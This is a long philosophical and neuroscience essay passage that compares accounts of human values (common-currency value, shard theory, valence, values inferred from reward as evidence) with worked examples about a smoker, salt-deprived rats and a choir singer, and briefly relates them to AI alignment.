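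Rich and Wallis tried a more direct test in 2016. They taught monkeys that certain pictures stood for 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 millilitres of juice, with two pictures for each amount. A computer program could identify the amount on offer from activity in the orbitofrontal cortex more often than chance. Hayden and Niv object that the program might have been distinguishing four different rewards, as it might distinguish a banana from a grape, without the neurons representing any of them as larger. They suggest showing a monkey two offers of 0.05 millilitres together, in a combination it has never seen. If the neurons use a common scale, their activity should resemble their response to 0.10. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried this.

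A 2015 experiment on people by Palminteri and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a fixed scale. Participants learned which of two options won money more often, and which of two others lost money less often. Suppose each win or loss is 50 cents, with a three-in-four chance for one option in each pair and a one-in-four chance for the other.

| Option | Average result in cents | Compared with the average for its pair |
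|---|---|---|
| Better option, winning pair | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| Worse option, winning pair | 12.5 | −12.5 |
| Better option, losing pair | −12.5 | 12.5 |
| Worse option, losing pair | −37.5 | −12.5 |

The researchers then offered people new combinations. When the choice was between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair, people tended to choose the one from the losing pair, even though it loses money and the other makes money. Hayden and Niv conclude that the participants had learned a policy of picking one option in each pair and avoiding the other, rather than what each option was worth.

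A brain that scored each result against the average for its pair would make the same mistake, as the last column shows. So the experiment is evidence against a scale on which a thing keeps the same score whatever it is compared with, but it doesn't rule out scores altogether.

Hayden and Niv also see a problem that better recordings wouldn't solve. Because researchers infer value from choices, neurons that reflected only an animal's preference would look just like neurons that encoded value. An experimenter could separate the two by changing which option people prefer without changing what the options are worth, for example by getting them to look at one option more. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes when experimenters shift preferences in this way. If a poster at the bus stop made the smoker reach for one brand over another, this signal might change too, even if the value of each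 brand stayed the same.

### When nothing outweighs anything

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, deny that there is any universal scale of value. Their example is a university choosing between two job candidates, each with a teaching score and an h-index, which measures how often other researchers cite their work. One candidate has an h-index of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10, and the other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7.

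Walasek and Brown call research and teaching "covering values", standards that make a comparison possible in a particular context. The first candidate is the better researcher and the second is the better teacher. But there is no further standard of "academic quality" on which 22 points of one could outweigh 3 points of the other, so the university has to pick one standard and decide by it. Trade-offs make sense only within a standard, as when a teacher who is very outgoing might make up for being slightly disorganised.

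This seems too strict. If the candidates' h-indices were 62 and 61 and their teaching scores 4 and 9, most universities would hire the second without hesitating. So they would have to be weighing the two standards, if only roughly.

People without a common scale could still rank their options on each standard. Suppose someone ranks three flats in the order A, B, C by rent; B, C, A by location; and C, A, B by size. If they prefer whichever of two flats ranks higher on more standards, they will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Walasek and Brown use Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining people's preferences to argue that anyone who relies on rankings will be inconsistent in some way like this. They count the fact that real people are often inconsistent as support for their view.

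Suppose half of a group of employers prefer candidate A, who has the better personality, and half prefer B, who works harder. Then a third candidate, S, who is very like A, applies. Typically B keeps about half the choices, while A and S share the rest. Walasek and Brown argue that a common currency would fix the exchange rate between personality and hard work, so a new candidate shouldn't affect how A compares with B. Sripada replies that a common currency can produce inconsistency too.

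That is true of an economist's utility function, Sripada says, but a brain has to build its scores over time. In the model he favours, attention shifts between the two qualities, and each candidate gains points when attention is on their strength. B collects all the points for hard work, while A and S compete for the points for personality. Random variation then decides which of the two finishes ahead. Byrnes's additive model works similarly, since the smoker's decision at dinner changed when her attention moved from the cigarette to her daughter.

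The reply lets us keep the scale as part of how the brain makes choices. But a score that depends on what someone happened to pay attention to is a poor measure of how much they value a thing.

### Shortcuts and habits

Sripada makes a larger concession about shortcuts. People often compare options on the most important feature and stop there if the difference is big enough. When they do this, they don't give any option an overall score, and Sripada accepts that they aren't choosing directly by value. He argues that value comes in earlier, because people learn from experience which shortcuts are worth using for which problems.

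Sripada gives a similar answer to a problem about the brain's several decision systems. According to the preprint *Multiple Decision-Making Systems and the Common Currency Hypothesis*, the theory that these systems compete seems incompatible with a single central measure of value. In Sripada's example, a planning system scores option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a system that has learned only a policy recommends B. The second system produces no scores to compare with the 12 and the 4. But the brain could compare how accurate, fast and effortful each system has been, and follow the better one.

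Some evidence suggests that the brain does work the way these accounts need. Kool, Gershman and Cushman found that people plan more when more money is at stake, but only in tasks where planning improves their results. If people simply tried harder for larger rewards, they would plan more whether or not planning helped.

Sripada's answer keeps value in the theory of decision-making, but it offers much less to a theory of values. The scale ranks planning against following a habit and doesn't rank things like a daughter or a cigarette, so nobody would learn from it what the smoker cares about.

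Some habits may involve no scores of any kind. In 2019 Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed that an action becomes habitual simply through repetition:

new H = old H + α × (x − old H)

H is the strength of the habit of taking an action in a given situation, and x is 1 if the person takes it this time and 0 if they do something else. If α is 0.1 and the smoker lights up at the bus stop ten times in a row, H rises from 0 to 0.65. Reward doesn't appear in the formula. She needs a reason other than habit to light up at first, but after enough repetitions the habit could continue without that reason. This would explain why Adams's well-trained rats kept pressing for food they now associated with nausea.

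The proposal helps Sotala in one respect. If habits contain no estimates of reward, then his definition rightly excludes the habit of the man who drives to his old address after moving house. The proposal is more awkward for Pope and Turner, because their definition includes such habits but they say that rewards build them. Byrnes would have to say either that the thought of turning down the old road has positive valence or that the man turns without deciding to.

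### What the three accounts would lose

If the critics are right that there is no common scale, Sotala's value function would have no single total to estimate, since a day with a good meal and a bad quarrel would contain two quantities that can't be added together. He might not mind this much, because he wanted to allow for inner conflict and could keep a separate estimate for each kind of reward. But his value learner has to rank possible outcomes for a person, and it couldn't rank two outcomes if each was better than the other on a different estimate.

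This matters more for Byrnes's account because he thinks a single signal keeps or discards every thought. A relative signal might be enough for that. A thought might survive because it was better than whatever the brain had recently been considering, just as the bacterium in his comparison needs no absolute measure of how good conditions are. The additive rule needs more, because each piece of a thought must keep the same valence when it appears in a different thought. An experiment like the one with two small offers of juice could test that directly.

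Pope and Turner's account would lose least. Hayden and Niv describe how a swarm of honeybees chooses a new home, which suggests how shards could compete without a shared scale. Possible sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, such as size and exposure to wind. A scout roughly checks three or four of these and signals to the others if the site seems good enough. The sites then compete for followers, and popular sites become more popular. This feedback largely determines which site the swarm chooses, although no bee has worked out the overall worth of any site.

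Shards could gather support in a brain in much the same way, which would fill the gap in Pope and Turner's account of how bids add up. But chance and a head start strongly affect the outcome of a race. If the smoking shard won because the packet was on the table when the evening began, its win would be weak evidence of which of the two she valued more.

### A taste the rats had always hated

Rats can reverse their response to a signal without any new experience of what it predicts. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes a study in which Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge trained rats that had never been short of salt. A small stick would come out of the cage wall with a sound, and the experimenters would squirt intensely salty water into the rats' mouths. The rats learned to shrink from the stick. Robinson and Berridge then injected them with drugs that induced a state of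 salt deficiency. The next time the stick appeared, the rats hurried over to sniff and nibble it, before they had tasted any salt in their new condition.

Amy Tindell and colleagues had found something similar using a sound instead of the stick. Neurons in a reward-related region responded strongly to the sound that signalled salt the first time the rats heard it while salt-deprived.

A stored TD estimate can't do this. It would have been negative after training, and it changes only through further errors, which the rats hadn't had. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, therefore add a number κ (kappa) for the state of the body. It is 1 when the body is in the same state as during learning, above 1 when an appetite grows, and below 1 when the animal has had its fill. They consider two ways in which it could change how attractive a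 signal is:

attraction = κ × V, or attraction = V + log κ

In their simulation, the learned value of a signal for intense salt levels off at about −1.3. If κ rises to 5, the first formula gives −6.5, so the rat should avoid the stick even more. Multiplying by a positive number can't turn dislike into attraction. The second formula gives −1.3 + 1.6 = 0.3, so the rat should approach. Zhang and colleagues use the first formula when something neutral becomes attractive or the reverse, and the second when a signal changes from bad to good.

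The formula describes the reversal without fully explaining it, because somebody has to choose κ and decide which signals it applies to. It also doesn't show how the rat's brain connects the taste of salt with the shortage of salt. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield discuss theories in which animals track their current and desired internal states. On such a theory, an inborn link between the taste of salt and the body's salt level would be enough to make the stick attractive.

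A world model alone wouldn't be enough. The rats could predict that the stick meant salt, but they had only ever found salt horrible. Adams and Dickinson's rats, by contrast, had eaten the pellets and been sick. Rats also don't always adjust so quickly. In other experiments, rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing when they were full, until they had tried the food on a full stomach. Salt may be a special case that evolution has prepared them for.

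The result fits Byrnes's account best, because it says innate drives can respond to a thought and override the learned guess. A drive that makes salt good for a deprived animal could react as soon as the stick brought salt to mind. Sotala already allowed feelings to depend on the state of the body, but a feeling that reverses like this can't simply be a learned value estimate. The result is harder to explain with shard theory, whose defenders say that a shard must trace back to past rewards in similar situations. For these rats, the stick had only ever led to something nasty. The defenders could accept inborn appetites as exceptions, but they would then have to say how many there are.

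Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to addiction. In their account, a sensitised dopamine system raises κ for drug signals but leaves predictions of enjoyment unchanged. A smoker could therefore feel a strong pull towards a cigarette that she correctly expects to be no better than the last one. Pober identified desire with the expectation of reward, but in this case desire grows while the expectation stays the same, and the smoker acts on the desire.

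### Learning from being told

The salt-deprived rats changed their behaviour because their bodies had changed. People can change theirs just because they are told something. In 2011 Jian Li, Mauricio Delgado and Elizabeth Phelps told people how likely various signals were to lead to a reward. Knowing the odds improved their choices. It also reduced the response to feedback in several brain regions involved in learning from reward, as if people had less left to learn from the outcomes.

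In 2016, Lauren Atlas and colleagues looked at whether words can undo a learned fear. Their participants saw two images, one of which sometimes came with an electric shock. Occasionally the experimenters switched the shock to the other image. They told one group about each switch and left a second group to find out from the shocks.

In the group that was told, responses in the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex changed with the instruction. Responses in the amygdala, a region important for detecting threats, instead followed the shocks themselves, to a similar degree in both groups. Someone in this experiment could know that an image was now safe while their amygdala still responded to it as a threat.

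The brain's value estimates don't depend only on reward history, and some parts of the brain respond much less to reasoning than others. Any account that reads a person's values from one region would therefore give different answers depending on the region. If a doctor told a smoker that a new drug had removed all the harm from cigarettes, some of her responses might change before she left the appointment and others only after months.

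However, these experiments are about means. Telling people which image brings a shock changes what they expect, but they already disliked shocks. Whether words can give someone a new end is a harder question.

In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argues that an agent built on reinforcement learning can't learn its reward function from reward. Something has to fix that function in advance, because it sets the standard by which all other learning succeeds or fails. An agent whose reward function ranks cheese above grapes may end up with grapes by accident or through ignorance, but it will go for the cheese if it knows what leads to what and makes no mistakes. Sripada regards it as an open question whether people are agents of this kind.

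In his account, people learn to value a particular football team, and biology supplies the basis for that learning. A boy enjoys watching athletes and being with his father and friends, and through these he becomes attached to the Detroit Lions. From then on, the team's wins are rewarding in themselves. Which team he becomes attached to depends on his family and city. On this account, culture could explain nearly all the differences between two people's values even if the underlying basis were the same in both.

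### Values learned from words

On a more radical view, human values are mainly linguistic concepts that people absorb from their culture and connect only loosely to reward. A child hears adults call things fair, selfish, brave or disgusting thousands of times. Her brain is constantly learning to predict what she will see and hear, much as a language model learns to predict text, so she forms these concepts whether or not anyone rewards her. They become prominent in her world model because people often talk about them and use them to judge one another.

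Reward enters later. Praise and blame attach good and bad feelings to words such as "right" and "wrong", and the feelings spread to whatever people in her culture mention alongside those words. This could explain why people's opinions on unrelated political questions so often go together. Someone who approves of one opinion and keeps hearing it alongside another will come to feel warmly about the other too.

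Hunger and cold produce strong, frequent rewards, but for a person who is fed and housed, such rewards are too rare to determine how she spends a Saturday. On the linguistic view, she then asks herself what she should do, and her brain produces a plan that fits how the people around her use "should". Living up to the plan can become rewarding and train new habits. The view predicts that social roles will strongly influence behavior in comfortable times and lose that influence when they threaten basic needs.

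Some of this is surely right. Nobody could value academic freedom or the separation of church and state without a language to describe them in. The view also explains why a book or a long conversation can change what someone cares about, which would be surprising if values changed only through rewards. But culture's influence doesn't look weak in hunger strikers, who let a cause they learned about from other people override their need for food.

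The linguistic view also has to explain why people care about some of the concepts they learn and not others. An anthropologist who has spent years among duellists may understand their idea of honour better than they do, and predict which insults will lead to a fight, without valuing honour herself. She and the duellists share the concept, but they feel and act differently in response to it. To explain that difference, the view relies on valence and reward, as its rivals do. It therefore explains a good deal about where the contents of people's values come from, but much less about what it is to value them.

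The same gap matters for machines. A language model trained on human writing should acquire detailed concepts of human values, because they help it predict the text. On the linguistic view, learning these concepts is the easy part of making a machine share those values. It is uncertain whether further training makes the model act on them or on something else that earned reward at the same time.

Pope and Turner acknowledge that their essay leaves out how people learn from their culture and do moral philosophy. That is a large omission for a theory of human values, since the values people are proudest of often come from one or the other. It is also relevant to the complaint that shard theory neglects top-down influence.

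Shard theory explains influence in the other direction well. In 2016 Anderson and colleagues had people search for coloured circles, some of which earned them money. Colours that had previously earned money kept catching people's attention, and the effect was greater in those who released more dopamine. A packet of cigarettes presumably catches a smoker's eye for the same reason. But neuroscientists have identified a separate network that directs attention according to a person's current goals, and those goals often come from what other people have said or done. Babies imitate others long before they can understand explanations.

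Another part of the complaint is that learning from reward needn't involve a concept. Someone may reach for juice because doing so was rewarded before, without ever thinking that they like juice. They may also plan to eat less sugar because they read a leaflet, without any reward having led them to the plan. Pope and Turner's account would then describe only some of what motivates people.

Suppose a fifteen-year-old girl has eaten bacon all her life, reads an article about pig farming and never eats it again. Her past rewards all favoured eating bacon. A shard theorist can say that years with the family dog had already given her a shard for protecting animals, and that the article linked it to pigs. Byrnes can say that she stopped because she imagines the approval of people she admires. A proponent of the linguistic view can say that the article led her to associate bacon with the word "cruel".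 To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know whether the article would have had the same effect on a girl who had never loved an animal, or on one whose friends would all laugh at her for giving up bacon.

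## Can people be wrong about their values, and improve them, on these accounts?

The girl who stopped eating bacon after reading about pig farming might say "I realised I'd always cared about animals" or "that article changed what I care about". Most people would take these as different claims, but the difference is hard to draw if her values are just the current state of some mechanism in her brain. The mechanism was in one state before the article and another afterwards, so she seems to have changed her values without learning anything about them.

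Sotala's definition and Pope and Turner's both allow a simple kind of mistake, since people can misjudge what is going on in their own brains. To pass the error test, a definition must also allow that the values themselves can be mistaken. The duellist may know exactly how he feels about honour and still be wrong to feel that way, and people who try to become better often think they are correcting mistakes of this kind.

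### Bad forecasts and surprises about oneself

On Sotala's definition, the most obvious way to be wrong about your values is to predict reward badly. Suppose a couple in a city love the idea of a cottage by the sea. Their brains predict a reward of 8 a day, but when they move they get 2, and TD learning will correct the estimate. According to *Reward Function Design*, an online guide to choosing rewards for AI systems, training makes a value function approximate the reward, but the two can differ in situations unlike those the system has met. If the same is true of people, their feelings would be least reliable about the biggest changes in their lives, which sounds right.

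The duellist's problem is different. His low estimate for backing down is accurate, because backing down would bring him shame again. Even a perfectly accurate value function could therefore lead him to die in a duel over an insult.

People may also avoid finding out that an estimate is too high. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, suggests that people pursue good surprises, which he measures by expected prediction error:

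U = V − V̂

V is the reward a person will really get on average, and V̂ is their current estimate of it. For the couple, U is 2 − 8 = −6, so they would avoid anything likely to correct their estimate, such as a wet week by the sea in February. Gershman cites evidence that people at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. Those people are avoiding a medical fact, and it is only a guess that people protect their values in the same way.

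Shard theory better explains how people can discover they were wrong about their own values. A man might always say his work comes first, until his wife falls ill and he realizes she matters more to him. His shard for her could have existed all along but been mostly inactive at the office, in which case he discovered a value he already had. But weeks at her bedside would also strengthen that shard, and the theory has no rule for deciding how much of its strength was there before she fell ill.

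It is also unclear what would make a shard itself mistaken. De Font-Reaulx thinks there must be a standard. His post *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes target states, which an agent pursues, from a success metric, which the agent uses to tell how valuable a state is. He agrees with Turner that agents typically don't learn to pursue reward as such. But someone who is still learning has to choose between a restaurant she likes and one she has never tried, and he doesn't see how to explain that choice unless reward provides a metric for both. If it does, a shard that kept sending her to the restaurant that was worse by that metric would be mistaken. Turner could answer that another shard leads her to try new places, and that it grew because novelty had been rewarded before. De Font-Reaulx's other argument relies on the brain having a common currency for value, for which the evidence is mixed.

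Byrnes defines values by self-report, which leaves very little room for error about one's own values, but his account of desire leaves more. The first bite of a bad sandwich corrects the brain's guess that it would be good, but if no innate drive responds, nothing shows that a guess was wrong. A man who has always lived under a monarchy and loves the idea of a republic may never get such a correction, except from his friends' reactions when he talks about it.

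### Reward signals as evidence

Wentworth and Lorell, in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), try to preserve the distinction between learning about one's values and changing them. They begin with the observation that people seem to have beliefs about their own values and to revise those beliefs in response to evidence. This is puzzling because some facts about what is would then have to be evidence about what ought to be, and philosophers since Hume have thought no plain fact could be.

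Wentworth and Lorell answer that the brain treats reward signals as evidence about its values. The reward doesn't constitute the values, just as a thermometer reading doesn't constitute a fever. For example, someone may think he values power even at some cost to other people, but feel much more squeamish than he expected when he gets the chance to step on somebody. On reflection, he realises he would have felt like this at any time, so his beliefs about his values have improved while the values themselves have stayed the same. Wentworth and Lorell do count the effects of ageing and pregnancy as a change in values, because these alter the body's rewards over a long period.

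These beliefs are about the person's values rather than the rewards, and Wentworth and Lorell compare those values to Harry Potter. People know him only through books and films, but a reader can still discover things about him and get things wrong. Supposing that all those pages depict one boy makes them much easier to summarise. Similarly, a person's values are real to the extent that one consistent valuation gives a short description of the rewards their brain receives. Wentworth and Lorell admit that someone's rewards might follow no such pattern, in which case a sceptic who denied that the person had values would be right.

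One reader argued that the salt-starved rats, which first hated a salty taste and then sought it out, had always valued keeping their bodies in balance. The reply was that the choice between saying this and saying their values changed depends on which description is shorter. If a rat's salt level rises and falls many times, "salt is good when the body lacks it" covers every reversal, whereas a list of changing values needs a new entry each time.

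The same method applies to the girl and the bacon. If she had always winced at limping dogs and enjoyed rescuing bees from the swimming pool, one valuation could cover her rewards before and after the article, and she discovered that she already cared about animals. If such things had never moved her, two valuations would describe her better, and the article changed her values. I think this improves on the three restatements, because it makes the difference between discovering a value and changing one depend on something an observer could look for.

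### What "real" could mean

Byrnes replied to Wentworth and Lorell that a concept in someone's mind could be real in three ways. It could correspond to something in the physical world, correspond to something in another domain, such as mathematics or the world of the Harry Potter books, or just be useful for predicting what the person is about to see, hear or feel. Byrnes thought their argument established only the third, although their comparison with Harry Potter suggested the second and the word "real" in their title suggested the first.

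The reply used the temperature of a gas as an example. In a simple statistical model, the temperature is a setting that determines how widely the particles' velocities spread. Someone who measured every velocity could estimate the temperature closely but not exactly. With 200 particles moving along a line, the estimate would be uncertain by about 10%, even though there is nothing else to measure. So a concept can help predict the physical world even when complete knowledge of that world would not settle every question about the concept. A computer program could also store the temperature as a number and generate the particles from it, which makes temperature real in Byrnes's second sense as well.

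That is a fair defence of talking about values, but it implies that some questions about them may have no answer. A reader who thinks Harry's parents were dentists is wrong, but no book settles what he ate on some ordinary Tuesday. Similarly, a mother could be wrong to think she has stopped loving her son, while there might be no fact about whether she values opera slightly more than ballet. The duellist's case is a more serious problem, because his rewards consistently favour honour. He is therefore right to believe that he values it, and Wentworth and Lorell's account leaves nothing else for him to be wrong about.

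### When the signal misleads

If reward is evidence of what a person values, some of it can be misleading. When half of a television screen turns blue, viewers assume the set is broken, since sets often break like that. Wentworth and Lorell think a drug rush is similar. A person who knows that drugs interfere with reward will attribute the rush to the drug rather than to a sudden change in what they value.

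This would give the smoker a reason to discount her craving, because she knows what nicotine does. But a man who knows exactly what caffeine does may still say that he values his morning coffee. Byrnes raises a similar difficulty. Some drug users say "I like this drug, it's awesome", and others say that it hacks their reward system. He thinks the difference is whether they like the thought of themselves pursuing the drug. In another of his examples, someone takes an allergy pill that makes them more and more tired. At first they might blame the pill, but at some point they give up on their work and go to bed because they want to. The pill makes them tired throughout, and only their attitude to it changes.

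Wentworth and Lorell's side answered that their model can include this. On their account, a drug and the thought of oneself pursuing it may bring different rewards, which the person would treat as evidence about different parts of their values. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the reward from the thought should count as more reliable evidence.

In the discussion of *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*, a reader described a sadist who feels good whenever he hurts somebody but doesn't endorse it and avoids doing it. His pleasure doesn't come from a drug, and he may feel it as regularly as other people enjoy music. The reader's intuition was that the sadist's refusal to hurt people shows what he values. Wentworth and Lorell can agree only if the sadist has an explanation for his pleasure other than his values, such as a quirk he was born with. But that explanation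 would also apply to the pleasure most people take in a baby's laugh, since they were born with whatever causes it.

Another reader imagined a person who loses all reward signals and gets a device that can program new ones. The person could restore their old excitement about solving problems, or choose to be thrilled by something they had never cared about. Most of us would want the old rewards back, which suggests we would judge the rewards by our values. The reply was that the brain stores estimates of what it values and could use them to restore the rewards, much as a messaging company might refill a wiped database from a temporary copy, even though it normally treats the database as the authority. This reply works if values are a pattern in a person's whole history of rewards, but not if they depend only on the rewards the brain produces now.

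*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) had already treated reward as evidence. It describes an agent that uses its reward signal to infer an unknown "true utility function" and then tries to satisfy that function. To remove the agent's incentive to wirehead, Everitt and Hutter added a requirement that its actions should not alter its belief about the function. Without a rule like this, an agent could look for experiences that convince it of something convenient, such as taking a pill that makes easy goals look like the right ones. People have no such rule built in, and can choose which friend to ask for advice based on the answer they want.

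### Why one signal can't easily do both jobs

De Font-Reaulx arrived at a similar view from what he calls the puzzle of reward. In the textbook picture, reward is both the signal that updates the agent's estimates and the target the agent is trying to get. In a person, the signal should be simple enough to come from innate signals, and the target should be something the person is really trying to achieve. It is hard to find anything that fits both descriptions.

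Nativism, the first option, holds that reward consists of innate signals triggered by things like food, sex and injury. These signals are useful for learning, but they make poor goals. If they were the goal, love and science would be mere means to them, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. Yet people see such behaviour, like compulsively scrolling through bad news, as something gone wrong, and can resist it when they think about it.

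On the second option, a person is rewarded by achieving goals they have acquired. Juechems and Summerfield hold a version of this view. It allows a parent to aim at a child's happiness for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx objects that proving a theorem and tasting sugar play very different parts in a person's life, so it would be odd if one theory of reward covered both. His main objection is that the view leads to a regress. People seem to learn their goals, and learning needs some standard of success. If that standard is another goal, the view has to explain where that goal came from.

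In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) propose that people first hold a new goal in working memory, which has limited capacity, and then, with consistent practice, form a simplified rule for what counts as success and move it to long-term memory. That would explain how an abstract outcome comes to work like a reward once someone has adopted it as a goal, but not why they adopted it.

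Gershman also tries to explain how agents choose goals. In his model, an agent picks a goal, gets a reward of 1 for reaching it, and picks goals by the expected prediction error, U. Suppose a girl learning to do a cartwheel expects a reward, V, of 0.3 from trying, but could get 0.8 with practice. U is 0.5, so the cartwheel is worth pursuing. Once she can do it and knows she can, U falls to 0 and she moves on to handstands. The agent can't keep U high by finding everything rewarding, because it would soon expect the reward and U would fall to 0.

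This stops the regress by giving the agent a standard it didn't choose. As an account of values, it seems to fit hobbies best. A mother who knows her daughter well is rarely surprised by her, but she doesn't move on to another child. Gershman allows for lasting attachments by mixing U with V, so that an agent with perfect estimates still prefers the better outcome. But V depends on a reward function, so explaining the mother's lasting values still requires saying what reward is.

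### Learning about a hidden quantity

De Font-Reaulx's solution is to give the two jobs to different things. Innate reward signals do the teaching. The target is what he calls basic value, a quantity the agent never observes directly. A hidden parameter θ (theta) fixes how much basic value each step has:

basic value of a step = uθ(s, a, s′)

Here the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′. It then receives a signal o, and it has beliefs about how likely each signal would be under each possible θ. It updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

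new b(θ) ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) × old b(θ)

The symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so they add up to 1. The agent acts on its average estimate across all the possibilities.

Suppose a retired teacher wonders whether to spend her Thursdays singing in a choir. Under θ1 an evening of singing has a basic value of 5, and under θ2 it has none. She gives θ1 a probability of 0.3, so her estimate is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. She comes home from the first rehearsal elated. Elation has a probability of 0.8 under θ1 and 0.2 under θ2, so

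new b(θ1) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

and her estimate rises to about 3.2. Now suppose she had drunk three glasses of wine beforehand, which make elation 90% likely whatever singing is worth. The new probability is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.63) = 0.3, the same as before, because the elation told her nothing about singing.

That is why de Font-Reaulx thinks a rational agent of this kind would not wirehead, since it would be producing misleading evidence about the thing it was after. He compares such evidence to optical illusions, which people can set aside once they know the source. The comparison fits the smoker poorly, because she knows what nicotine does and smokes anyway, whereas someone who knows that two lines are equal may still see one as longer but isn't tempted to act on it.

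In an online comment posted as paul dfr, De Font-Reaulx adds that an agent unsure whether its reward signal is accurate has reason to hesitate before doing anything irreversible, since it might later learn that it was wrong about what was valuable. People reason this way about tattoos and having children.

Ordinary TD learning from the signal will also reach the right estimates, without Bayes' rule, in the simple case where the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state, provided the signal is unbiased. An unbiased signal may be too high or too low on any one occasion, but for each step it averages out to the basic value. If singing is worth 5, for example, signals of 3, 8 and 4 are all wrong but average 5.

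Learning fails when the signal is systematically misleading. De Font-Reaulx's example is an agent whose θ favours healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar. If an apple has a basic value of 3 and a donut 1, but the signals average 2 for the apple and 6 for the donut, the agent's estimates settle at 2 and 6. Eating more donuts only makes the agent more confident. An agent using Bayes' rule can also fail if it doesn't consider the possibility that its taste for sugar is misleading.

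He thinks reflection can help. For example, a person wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories, and wants it less. But the label helps only someone who already believes that health matters to basic value. She might have got that belief from other signals, such as feeling sick after her last box of donuts. If all her signals had favoured sugar, she would have had to start with the belief or get it from someone else.

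### What fixes θ?

In a machine, θ could stand for what its user wants, in which case there is a fact about θ outside the machine, but nobody has set a θ for human beings in that way.

De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines someone called Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. Kurt's estimates of holiness can explain everything he does, even if nothing in the world is holy. De Font-Reaulx says it is a further question whether anything makes people's value estimates accurate.

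This division of labour is sensible for psychology, but we can't apply the error test without answering the further question. If nothing is holy, Kurt's estimates can't get better, however much he learns. The convergence results assume a true θ for the estimates to converge on. If there isn't one, the results only show how a mind would behave if there were.

A person's values might be the pattern in their rewards, as Wentworth and Lorell propose. Then a lifelong pleasure in sugar is among those values, and de Font-Reaulx's example of a misleading signal becomes very hard to describe. Values might instead be whatever evolution selected the reward signals for. Wentworth and Lorell reject this, arguing that a person's values are in the rewards evolution actually produced, just as the Harry Potter of the books may differ from the one in Rowling's head. This second account would also mean that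 anyone who is happily childless is mistaken about what they value.

The remaining candidate for the standard of correctness is what is really good. In his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx argues that rational agents represent an option's value much as they represent its weight, as something independent of them. He also suggests that evolution has plausibly tuned people to read their signals in ways that steer them towards what is good for them. Philosophers have long debated similar ideas about desire. McCormack (2023) compares the view that a desire to do something is a belief that there is a reason to do it with the view that the desire presents doing it as good, roughly as sight presents a table as brown. If either view is right, the duellist can be straightforwardly wrong about honour. But this would no longer define values in terms of the brain, because the standard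 of correctness would lie outside it.

Basic value differs from what people ordinarily mean by "values" in at least one way, because people have many values and basic value is a single quantity. On de Font-Reaulx's account, every motivational state aims to track expected basic value. This seems to imply that the smoker loves her daughter as a source of something else. De Font-Reaulx could answer that her daughter's welfare has basic value in the way a stone has weight, and that nobody thinks of a stone as a means to weight. The smoker's values, in the ordinary sense, would then be the things she estimates to have high basic value.

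On this reading, she can be wrong about her daughter's welfare, her own motives and even what is worth caring about, which is more than the three restatements allow. The endorsement test is harder to meet, since her brain may also give a cigarette a high estimate. De Font-Reaulx would have to say that she endorses the estimates she would keep after discounting bad evidence, and a lot would then depend on how she reflects.

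### Where reflection might end

The guidance test, which requires an account to explain why a value bears on what to do, matters most when someone is still deciding. A smoker deciding whether to go outside gets no help from hearing that she will do whatever has the higher value estimate, the stronger shard or the more positive valence.

Byrnes thinks it is a mistake to look for any further authority. He imagines telling someone that it is important to wear trousers with an even number of belt loops. When they ask why, he can only answer that the number would otherwise be odd, which doesn't persuade them. If he says instead that a principle would bring justice to the oppressed, they listen, because that thought already appeals to them. On his account, moral reasoning is a series of such thoughts, and valence guides each step. For example, a person imagines a child suffering, wonders whether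 to trust their gut, pictures what their friends would think, finds that some of the resulting preferences conflict, and thinks some more.

He denies that this leads to apathy. He argues that if there is no true morality, people have no more reason to do nothing than to seek justice, and they still have to decide. This is a good answer to someone who fears that understanding the brain will leave them with no motives, but it doesn't settle which of two motives the smoker should follow.

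Byrnes also doubts that reflection has a fixed endpoint. In mathematics, accepting certain axioms commits someone to everything that follows from them, whatever order they prove it in, but reflection can change the rules a person reflects by. Suppose a man wonders whether to give most of his income to strangers. If he has just caught his intuitions in a mistake, he may come to like following arguments wherever they lead, and then a good argument for giving will persuade him. The same argument will fail if he has come to like trusting his gut, as he may after watching a clever argument lead a friend into disaster. If he learned of both episodes, his conclusion could depend on which came first, or he could keep returning to views he had abandoned.

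Even if everyone's reflection did settle somewhere, Byrnes expects different people to settle in different places. Nearly all humans have the same kinds of innate drive, but in different strengths. Someone who feels strong compassion and little desire for revenge will weigh mercy against punishment differently from someone with the opposite temperament. Upbringing adds to these differences. One of Wentworth and Lorell's readers described a child who learns to feel good about dutiful work because her friends do, and who, with different parents, would have learned to love puzzles. Looking back, people aren't always sure whether to endorse such influences.

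This bears on coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Byrnes worries that many equally plausible versions of the procedure would give importantly different results. He also suspects that changes in human values over the generations are closer to a random walk than to progress, and look like progress because each generation judges by its own values. He would like future people to have room for moral growth and a world with friendship, play and very little suffering, but he notices that these hopes conflict, because moral growth might lead people away from friendship and play.

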